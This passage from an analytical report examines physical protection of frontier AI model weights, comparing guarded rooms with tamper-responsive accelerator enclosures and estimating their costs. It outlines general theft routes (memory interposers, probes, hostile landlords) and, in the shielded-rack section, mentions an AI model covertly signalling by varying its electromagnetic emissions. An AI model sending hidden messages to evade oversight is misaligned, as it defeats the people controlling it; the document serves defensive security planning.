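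A five-minute response can still be enough, because the guards only have to arrive before the intruder leaves with a copy. Fitting an interposer, restarting the server and recording something useful would probably take longer than that. An intruder who saved time by pulling out the whole server would cut the power to its HBM, and the weights stored there would soon fade. However, a state could rehearse on identical servers, and the alarm helps little if the guards are outnumbered or bribed.

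For the company, a room is much more practical than a sealed box. Coolant pipes and network cables can run freely between the machines inside, and technicians can replace a failed part without destroying any keys. RAND has extended its framework to algorithmic insights, the know-how behind AI progress, which is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. The Red Zone's soundproofing protects some of those conversations, which no accelerator enclosure could do.

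Inside the room, servers that process the most sensitive models go in shielded racks, which must weaken radio signals by 100 decibels from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz. The shielding is meant to stop attackers from reading a processor's emissions, and to stop an AI model from sending messages by varying those emissions. It doesn't detect tampering, and the rack specification doesn't include a door alarm.

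Hardware also limits how fast data can leave a Weight Enclave over the network, though the draft lets each company set the exact limit. At one megabit per second, for example, a one-terabyte model would take about three months to transfer out. The limit makes physical theft relatively more attractive, since a one-terabyte drive fits in a pocket. Transfers above the limit have to travel on encrypted drives, so a person carrying storage out of the building may not look unusual.

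### Four attackers and what would stop them

The guarded room is a strong defence against an outside intruder and may be enough. Tamper response on the accelerators would matter mainly if the guards lost control of the site. If soldiers seized a data centre, a tamper-responsive enclosure could erase the weights before anyone got a probe inside, whereas the room's alarm would only alert responders who couldn't enter the site.

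A technician with authorised access is harder to stop, because the alarms are designed to let them through. The draft requires two authorised people to be present at all times, both with the highest of the company's own five clearance levels. Anyone else, including an engineer from the chip maker, needs a continuous escort and a log of everything they do. A dishonest technician therefore has to recruit or deceive the second person. Deception may be easier, since an interposer is thin and fitting one looks much like replacing a memory module. Thiergart and colleagues also concede that private companies can't vet staff as deeply as a government can, and that government help may be necessary.

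A tamper-responsive enclosure would erase the weights when opened, whether or not the observer was paying attention and whether the person opening it was a spy or an honest engineer. A technician could leave a probe inside during a repair, so the safest policy would be to replace sealed units whole and never let on-site staff reseal them.

A guarded room does not protect an AI company that rents it from a building operator who wants to steal its weights, because the guards work for the operator and the windowless walls hide the theft. The tenant could bring its own guards and lock its own room, but it would still depend on the operator for power and cooling. The draft also lets a company's own chief security officer or site security manager certify the facility, whereas the intelligence community would use a government authority. Thiergart and colleagues list the value of self-certification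 as an open question.

Even if a data centre's landlord is honest, a neighbouring tenant may be hostile. *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Feldman, 2026) warns that a Chinese company could rent the server next door. Walls and shielded racks help against such a tenant, although the draft standard leaves open how to isolate shared power, cooling and fire suppression. If the landlord is hostile, the main defence has to be in the hardware, such as a sealed accelerator with an erasable signing key like the IBM 4758's.

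Once someone removes a server, the room no longer protects it. The HBM loses its contents without power, but the drives keep the encrypted weights. The draft suggests storing each accelerator's identity key in fuses, which don't need power. The company can stop trusting that identity as soon as it notices the loss. A stored key that decrypts the drives is a greater danger, because the thief would have both the ciphertext and the key, with unlimited time to extract the key. A battery-powered enclosure would erase that key when opened.

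Removal can also be routine, for example when a company returns a faulty accelerator under warranty. NIST's text on tamper protection covers the whole life of a system, including disposal, but the SL5 guidance mentions only design, manufacturing and integration. A company could close this gap cheaply by destroying faulty accelerators on site and forgoing the refund.

### Sealed hardware in a rival's data centre

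Treaty verification normally has to allow for a hostile operator, since a government may own both the data centre and the guards. The Oxford report *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore relies more on hardware protection, with enclosures around either whole servers or single chips. SR-9 doesn't specify an enclosure size, so an AI company could use either.

The strongest reply is that the attacker would then be a state, and Petrie and Aarne thought a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures. A secretly broken enclosure might be worse than none, because the other country would keep trusting the enclosure's signed reports.

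The Oxford report partly answers this by combining sealed servers with devices that sample network traffic. A cheating government would have to defeat the enclosure and also keep the traffic consistent with its false reports. This is a good argument for using enclosures as one of several checks on how a country uses its chips. It is a weaker argument for using them to protect weights, since a probe inside a server needn't change the network traffic.

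### Inspection as in nuclear safeguards

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that tamper evidence, backed by inspection, is the right standard for governance hardware. Its model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which seals containers of nuclear material, films storage areas and sends inspectors to check what is there. The agency can't physically prevent a government from taking the material, but it aims to detect the diversion early enough for other countries to react.

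The argument is stronger because seals and cameras already exist, while the paper cites an estimate of 18 months to four years just to develop on-chip governance mechanisms. An AI company pursuing SL5 would only have to equip its own Weight Enclaves, but development alone could still last beyond 2028.

Another proposal relies on the building even more heavily. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes monitoring devices that countries could add to existing AI hardware, with guards, access controls and inspections to ensure that the devices are correctly installed and wired. Inspectors wouldn't need to examine the silicon in depth. In the discussion under *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a reader objected that a government could build data centres the inspectors knew nothing about. The reply acknowledged this as an important problem outside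 the proposal's scope. Accelerator enclosures also can't reveal a data centre full of unsealed chips.

The best objection to comparing model weights with nuclear material is that inspectors can discover missing uranium, while copying a model leaves the original in place. A broken seal might show that somebody opened the server, but not whether they took a copy. A government that diverts nuclear material also has to turn it into a weapon, which gives others some time to respond, whereas stolen weights are usable as soon as the thief has enough GPUs to run them.

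This objection doesn't defeat the paper's own argument, which is about compliance with rules on computing. A large training run lasts for weeks or months, so an inspector can still find a broken seal and report it before the run ends.

### Adoption up to December 2026

The March draft seems to be the only version so far. A web edition of the SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), updated on 4 June, is still version 0.1 and contains 43 controls. NIST has started related work and released an initial public draft of *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) in July.

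No AI company or chip maker appears to have publicly committed to SR-9. Thiergart and colleagues thank security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, among others, but note that being listed in the acknowledgements doesn't necessarily mean endorsement. Chip providers also took part in the task force's discussions, but NVIDIA's published threat model still excludes sophisticated physical attacks.

The leading companies may be some way from SL5 in general. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) recounts a Financial Times report of 4 December that placed both companies at or just below the third of RAND's five levels. The newspaper relied on two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report. Anthropic disputed how the assessments had been described, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to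 its internal systems. However, in its August risk report, Anthropic put sophisticated insiders and some state attacks outside the scope of its current safeguards, and said that no frontier developer was secure enough against them. A company in that position probably has weaknesses it can fix more cheaply before paying for sealed accelerators, but chips have long lead times, so it would have to start asking for them now.

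## The cost of a tamper-responsive accelerator server: a worked estimate

Nobody appears to have published a price, or even an estimate, for a tamper-responsive GPU server. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* notes that secure hardware will "inevitably add costs" for research, testing and parts, but gives no figure. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the published literature hasn't addressed how much performance an accelerator would lose if all its data passed through a guarantee processor.

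Petrie and Aarne offered a rough guess at how much flexHEG could add to the cost of a data centre before becoming a significant burden: 1–2% in typical cases, 5% if regulation required it, and 20% with "high-level buy-in". These percentages describe what buyers might accept, not what an enclosure would cost, but they can serve as a budget against which to compare a cost estimate.

AVADirect's *Supermicro GPU SuperServer SYS-A21GE-NBRT-G1* page lists a server with eight B200 GPUs at $402,338. Prices for 72-GPU racks are less certain. Tom's Hardware reports $2.8–3.4 million for a GB200 rack and $6–6.5 million for the newer GB300. The investment firm Wing VC's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* puts the GB300 at about $5 million, based on purchase orders reviewed in August 2026. The table uses round figures for both machines.

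| flexHEG cost limit | $400,000 server | $5 million rack |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2%, typical cases | $4,000–8,000 | $50,000–100,000 |
| 5%, under regulation | $20,000 | $250,000 |
| 20%, with high-level support | $80,000 | $1,000,000 |

### HSM prices as a reference point

*IBM Tweaks More Power Systems Peripherals* (Prickett Morgan, 2016) gives prices of $12,000 for the IBM 4767 and $9,250 for its predecessor. IBM says the 4767 has the highest certification level for commercial cryptographic devices. IBM sells the current 4770 through its representatives and doesn't list a price. Private Machines doesn't appear to publish a price for the ENFORCER.

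Some Level 3 products cost more than that Level 4 card. CDW's *Thales SafeNet Luna Network Hardware Security Modules A790* page lists a network HSM at $38,786, and CDW's *Thales SafeNet Luna S790 32MB Network Hardware Security Module* page describes a related model as Level 3. The Thales price covers a complete appliance with its own case and network ports, while IBM's card needs a host computer. HSM prices are therefore a poor guide to the cost of a tamper mesh.

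Scaling the IBM price by volume gives an absurdly high estimate. According to IBM (2021), the 4769, a later card in the same family, measures 64 by 168 mm. If the 4767 was about that size and 18 mm thick, its volume was about 0.2 litres. Supermicro lists the eight-GPU server at 449 by 439 by 843 mm, or 166 litres. At the card's price per litre, protecting the server would cost about $10 million, 25 times the server's own price.

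Scaling by power instead gives a cost of at least $2.2 million to protect a server drawing 14 kilowatts. An expansion slot supplies at most 75 watts, so the card costs at least $160 per watt.

Neither method works, because the costs of an enclosure's parts scale differently. The mesh covers the surface, and the server has only 63 times the card's surface area, though about 850 times its volume. Cooling costs depend on heat, and the cost of sealing cable entries depends on the number of cables. A large enclosure needs much the same secure microcontroller as a small one. Most of the card's $12,000 price presumably covers its processor, firmware, validation and small production run, and these costs would not be 63 times higher for a GPU server.

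### Parts for an eight-GPU enclosure

Suppose a manufacturer encloses the GPUs, the host processors, their memory and the wiring between them. The power supplies and encrypted drives stay outside, where a technician can replace them. When the enclosure detects a breach, it overwrites the HBM and destroys a signing key installed at the factory. Dollar amounts in this estimate that have no named source are assumptions, and they include the seller's profit.

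| Addition | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing cover, 1.9 square metres | $1,000 | $2,500 | $6,000 |
| Secure microcontroller, sensors, battery and capacitors | $200 | $500 | $1,500 |
| Redesigned cooling | $1,000 | $4,000 | $10,000 |
| Sealed cable and pipe entries | $500 | $1,500 | $4,000 |
| Assembly, testing and key installation | $500 | $1,500 | $3,500 |
| Total | $3,200 | $10,000 | $25,000 |

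Cooling is the largest item in the central case because the Supermicro server is air-cooled, and a sealed version would need liquid cooling. Tom's Hardware reports a Morgan Stanley estimate of about $50,000 for all the cooling hardware in a GB300 rack, or roughly $700 per GPU. Eight GPUs would need about $5,600 of similar equipment, less whatever the manufacturer saved on fans and heat sinks. The low case assumes a server that already uses liquid cooling, which would need only protected openings for its pipes.

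The cost of the cover is the least certain item. The central estimate is about $1,300 per square metre, based on mass-produced printed circuit panels. At that rate, the mesh around an IBM card would cost about $40. If the mesh instead made up a tenth of the card's price, covering the server at the same price per square metre would cost about $76,000. IBM's manufacturing process is intricate and its production run is small, so a mass-produced panel should be much cheaper, but no public figure confirms this.

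### Development, validation and waiting time

Petrie and Aarne's $10–100 million programme was for a whole flexHEG system with a tamper-evident enclosure. A tamper-responsive enclosure without the guarantee processor might cost $20 million to develop, with a low case of $10 million and a high case of $50 million.

The government's fees are small by comparison. NIST charges $19,000 in 2026 to review a new Level 4 module, $1,500 more than for Level 3. An extended review adds $4,000. If the vendor submits a new source of random numbers, reviewing it costs another $5,500, plus $1,500 if that review is extended. These fees total at most $30,000.

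Testing laboratories set their own fees, according to NIST's *Information on CST Lab Accreditation and Fees* (2016). *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* (Menting, 2025) estimates that the whole FIPS 140-3 process can easily cost an HSM maker more than $200,000, including consultants. A Level 4 server would probably cost more to test than a typical HSM.

The destroyed samples could cost more than all these fees. If the laboratory broke into five complete servers, the vendor would lose $2 million of hardware. The vendor might persuade the laboratory to drill into samples with faulty GPUs, since the mesh doesn't depend on them, but the erasure tests would need working GPUs.

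Development, fees and samples come to about $22 million, or $2,200 per server across 10,000 servers. The cost per server depends heavily on production volume, ranging from about $200 with $10 million of development and 50,000 servers to $26,000 with $50 million of development and 2,000 servers.

atsec's *Cryptographic Testing* page lists a Level 1 hardware certificate for a related component, the NVIDIA Vera PSC Cryptographic Module, dated 23 November 2026. Level 1 has almost no physical requirements, so the maker of a sealed server would still have to do most of the work on the enclosure.

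The wait has shortened since Menting estimated 18 to 30 months for the whole process and described a queue of nearly two years before review. Lawlor (2025) counted 236 modules in process that September and reported a target of clearing the queue by mid-2026. NIST's list of 24 November 2026 has 182 in process. It names 12 modules awaiting review, eight of which had reached that stage within the previous four weeks. The other four, all storage products from SK hynix, had waited about a year or more.

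Two hardware modules that went through the queue during this period still took about a year. sec-certs recorded at least 377 days for an Amazon network security module and 341 days for an Intel one. A software module might be quicker. Archer (2026), in *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*, expected one submitted in May to receive its certificate before the end of the year.

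A year of validation is a long time for a product that NVIDIA may replace after one or two years. If an operator kept a $400,000 server idle for one year of its four-year life, the delay would cost $100,000, more than the enclosure in any of these cases. AI companies would therefore probably use sealed servers before validation was complete.

### How often a sealed server needs repair

If a share *f* of GPUs needs replacing each year and failures are independent, the chance that all *n* GPUs in an enclosure survive the year is (1 − *f*)^*n*. The chance that somebody has to open it at least once is therefore:

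1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

At a failure rate of 5%, this is 34% for eight GPUs and 97.5% for 72.

Published failure rates mostly count interruptions to training, not GPUs that needed replacing. *Terrestrial GPU Annual Failure Rate* uses data from Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs, which was interrupted 148 times in 54 days by faults attributed to GPUs. That is an annual interruption rate of 6.1% per GPU. The page assumes that about half of GPU-related interruptions require a physical replacement and adopts a central annual failure rate of 4%.

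NVIDIA's warranty spending suggests that the rate could be lower. Notebookcheck reports that warranty claims cost NVIDIA 0.9% of its GPU sales in the last quarter of 2025. That figure is a share of revenue rather than of chips, and it covers more than data-centre GPUs, so the 1% row below is only a low case.

| GPUs replaced per year | Chance of opening an 8-GPU server | Chance of opening a 72-GPU rack |
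|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.7% | 51.5% |
| 4% | 27.9% | 94.7% |
| 5% | 33.7% | 97.5% |
| 6.1% | 39.6% | 98.9% |

The table's figures can be roughly checked against IBM's AI clusters, for which *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2–5% per month, with many failures requiring vendor repair. If those rates are per server, 21–46% of servers would fail at least once a year. The table's figures for an eight-GPU server, at annual failure rates of 4–6.1% per GPU, fall within that range, although IBM's rates include parts other than GPUs.

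Software can deal with many faults without anyone opening the server. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a job with about 32,000 GPUs, 78% of them related to hardware. This is about 0.65 hardware interruptions per server per year, roughly twice the rate at which an eight-GPU server would need a new GPU at *f* = 4%. GPUs can also avoid some memory problems by switching to spare rows of memory. *Terrestrial GPU Annual Failure Rate* estimates that about 10% of H100s have an uncorrectable HBM error each year, but that this switching avoids 92% of these problems.

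A sealed case makes the remaining faults harder to diagnose. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes how operators of a cluster with 504 B200 GPUs removed servers from use because of confirmed defects, slow performance or caution. If a server is sealed, a technician can't open the case to check a suspicious part, as they could with an ordinary server, so the operator has to either trust the server or send it away.

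### Resealing servers or leaving failed GPUs in place

An authorised factory could open a faulty server, replace the GPU, fit a new cover and install a new signing key. In the central case, the factory charges $5,000 on top of the ordinary repair cost, and the repair takes 25 days longer than an ordinary one. A $400,000 server with a four-year life costs about $274 per day, so the delay adds about $7,000.

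Epoch AI's model of a large data centre supports this way of pricing lost time. It puts the total annual cost at $8.5 million per megawatt, including energy. A 140-kilowatt rack would therefore cost about $1.2 million per year, close to the $1.25 million obtained by dividing its purchase price by four.

At an annual failure rate of 4%, eight GPUs have 1.28 failures on average over four years. At $12,000 each, repairs add about $15,000, or almost 4% of the purchase price. The added cost would be $2,000 with a 1% failure rate, ten extra days and a $3,000 factory charge, and about $52,000 with a 6.1% rate, 60 days and a $10,000 charge.

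The operator could instead leave failed GPUs in place. After four years, 15% of the GPUs would have failed, and the average loss of capacity over the period would be 7.7%, or $31,000 per server. This estimate assumes that the software can use the remaining GPUs. If a job needs all eight, the first failure makes the server unusable for that job, and the average loss rises to 44%, or about $177,000.

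Keeping one of the eight GPUs as a spare from the start would avoid that, but it would take up 12.5% of the server's capacity, worth $50,000. There would still be about a one-in-three chance of a second failure within four years. Resealing is cheaper for a single server.

A 72-GPU rack makes resealing much more expensive, because one failed GPU takes 71 others out of service. With 25 extra days of downtime and a $15,000 factory charge, each opening costs about $100,000. A rack would average 11.5 failures in four years, so repairing each one separately would cost $1.15 million, or 23% of the purchase price.

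Leaving the failures in place costs the same 7.7% as before, which is $385,000 for a rack. Opening the rack once a year to replace all the dead GPUs would cost about as much, with $300,000 for the three openings and $100,000 for the average 2% of capacity lost between them.

*Story of Two GPUs* (2025) gives an independent estimate of spare capacity. It uses two and a half years of failure data from the Delta supercomputer to project that larger systems would need 5–20% more hardware to handle GPU failures. The extra hardware would cost $20,000–80,000 per eight-GPU server or $250,000–1 million per rack. However, Delta's operators can open their machines, so an AI company would need some of this spare capacity even without an enclosure.

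Sealing each tray separately would avoid most of the rack's repair problem. The 72 GPUs in a GB300 rack sit in 18 compute trays, each worth at most about $280,000. An operator could swap a faulty sealed tray for a spare and send it to the factory while the rest of the rack kept working. Each failure would then cost about $10,000, for a total of $112,000 over four years.

The drawback of enclosing each tray separately is that the connections between trays would run outside the enclosures. This design would therefore suit a Vera Rubin rack, which encrypts NVLink traffic across the whole rack, better than a Blackwell one.

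New hardware tends to fail more often. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of early-life accelerators whose availability rose from 86.3% in the first month to 98.3% in the last, as its operators improved their fault handling. To catch early failures, a manufacturer could run each server for a week before sealing it. That would cost about $1,900 in lost time, much less than a later trip to the factory.

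### False alarms in a fleet of 100,000 GPUs

A company with 100,000 GPUs in sealed eight-GPU servers would have 12,500 servers, worth $5 billion in total. *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers* (Hoffman and Smith, 2026) warns that a failure rate of 0.01% is "a daily guarantee" with more than 10,000 GPUs. If each server's enclosure had a 0.01% chance of a false alarm per day, the company would average 456 false alarms per year.

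If the response only erases keys, the GPUs survive. But the erased keys include the factory-installed signing key, so the server has to go back for inspection and a new key, which costs $12,000 as before. The alarm also interrupts any training job running on the server. If the job uses the whole fleet and loses 15 minutes of work, that costs another $36,000, for a total of $48,000 per false alarm.

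If the tamper response destroys the GPUs, the company has to replace a $400,000 server as well as restart the job, for a total cost of $436,000.

| False alarms per server per year | Fleet total per year | Annual cost if keys are erased | Annual cost if GPUs are destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 12.5 | $0.6 million | $5.5 million |
| 1% | 125 | $6 million | $55 million |
| 3.65% (0.01% per day) | 456 | $22 million | $199 million |

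At a rate of 1% per server per year, false alarms that erase keys would add about 0.5% to the cost of the servers over four years, and destructive false alarms would add 4.4%. Keeping the cost of destructive false alarms below 1% of the cost of the servers would require no more than about one per 430 server-years.

Key-erasing alarms at these rates would be few compared with ordinary faults. At 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, a fleet of this size would have about 29 interruptions a day, compared with one false alarm every three days at the 1% rate.

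A single fault that triggered many enclosures at once could do far more damage than we would expect from these averages. If a cooling failure or a bad firmware update set off every enclosure in a building, the company might lose thousands of servers on the same day. The factory would have a huge backlog if the tamper response was erasure, and if it was destruction, the company would have to replace the GPUs when they might already be sold out.

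No published test shows that a sensor around a GPU server could achieve any of these rates. The Anti-Tamper Radio went ten days without a false alarm, which rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 0.3 per day, or 110 per year. Ruling out a rate above 1% per year would take about 300 server-years without a false alarm, such as 300 servers running for a year.

Owners can also trigger the tamper response by letting a battery run down, as with IBM's cards. A fleet of 12,500 sealed servers would need a careful schedule for replacing batteries. The estimate includes $300 per server per year for this and other routine checks, with a range of $100 to $1,000.

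### The total for a server and a rack

The next table adds up the four-year cost for an eight-GPU server whose tamper response erases keys and memory but leaves the GPUs intact.

| Cost over four years | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclosure hardware | $3,200 | $10,000 | $25,000 |
| Development and validation | $200 | $2,200 | $26,000 |
| Repairs | $2,000 | $15,000 | $52,000 |
| False alarms | $200 | $1,900 | $7,000 |
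| Battery and routine checks | $400 | $1,200 | $4,000 |
| Total | $6,000 | $30,300 | $114,000 |
| Share of $400,000 | 1.5% | 7.6% | 28.5% |

The central estimate exceeds the 5% limit for regulation but is well within the 20% limit for high-level support. Only the low case meets the limit for typical conditions, and it requires every assumption to be favourable. Petrie and Aarne's limits apply to the cost of the whole data centre, which makes the result slightly more favourable. At Epoch AI's rate, a 14-kilowatt server costs about $476,000 over four years, including power and its share of the building, and the central estimate is 6.4% of that.

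These totals assume that the chip maker helps the enclosure overwrite the HBM reliably, so they exclude the cost of encrypting it.

Under the central assumptions, sealing trays is better than sealing the whole rack. Development costs the same $20 million, but that cost is spread across about 1,100 racks, which hold as many GPUs as the 10,000 servers.

| Cost over four years | Whole rack sealed | 18 compute trays sealed |
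|---|---|---|
| Enclosure hardware | $50,000 | $72,000 |
| Development and validation | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| GPU failures | $385,000 | $112,000 |
| False alarms | $5,000 | $33,000 |
| Batteries and routine checks | $5,000 | $22,000 |
| Total | $486,000 | $258,000 |
| Share of $5 million | 9.7% | 5.2% |

The enclosure hardware for a whole rack costs only about 1% of the purchase price, because the rack has less surface per GPU and already uses liquid cooling. But leaving failed GPUs in place costs more than everything else combined. Validation is also more expensive, since breaking into five complete racks would destroy $25 million of equipment.

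### Which assumption matters most

The table below changes one part of the server estimate at a time and keeps the others at their central values.

| Input | Range | Total per server |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms that destroy the GPUs | 0.1% to 3.65% per year | $30,100–92,100 |
| Cost of each repair | 10 days and $3,000, to 60 days and $10,000 | $22,600–49,300 |
| Enclosure hardware | $3,200 to $25,000 | $23,500–45,300 |
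| GPU failure rate | 1% to 6.1% per year | $19,100–38,700 |
| Number of servers sharing development costs | 50,000 to 2,000 | $28,500–39,200 |
| False alarms that erase keys | 0.1% to 3.65% per year | $28,600–35,400 |

If the response only erases secrets, the cost of each repair affects the total cost most. A manufacturer could reduce the repair cost by opening a resealing centre near its largest customers and keeping spare sealed servers there. With a ten-day delay and a $3,000 charge, the total falls to 5.7% of the server's price, close to the limit for regulation.

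If the tamper response destroys the GPUs, the false-alarm rate matters far more. Even at a rate of 1% per year, destruction raises the total cost from $30,300 to about $46,000, or 11.5%. That extra cost might be justified to enforce a treaty, but not just to keep a company's weights secret.

The price of the mesh could still change this ranking. If a large cover cost $76,000, the total would be about $104,000, or 26% of the server's price, which is above even the 20% limit. A circuit board manufacturer's quotation for two square metres of fine mesh would remove much of that uncertainty, and would cost far less than a year of false-alarm data.
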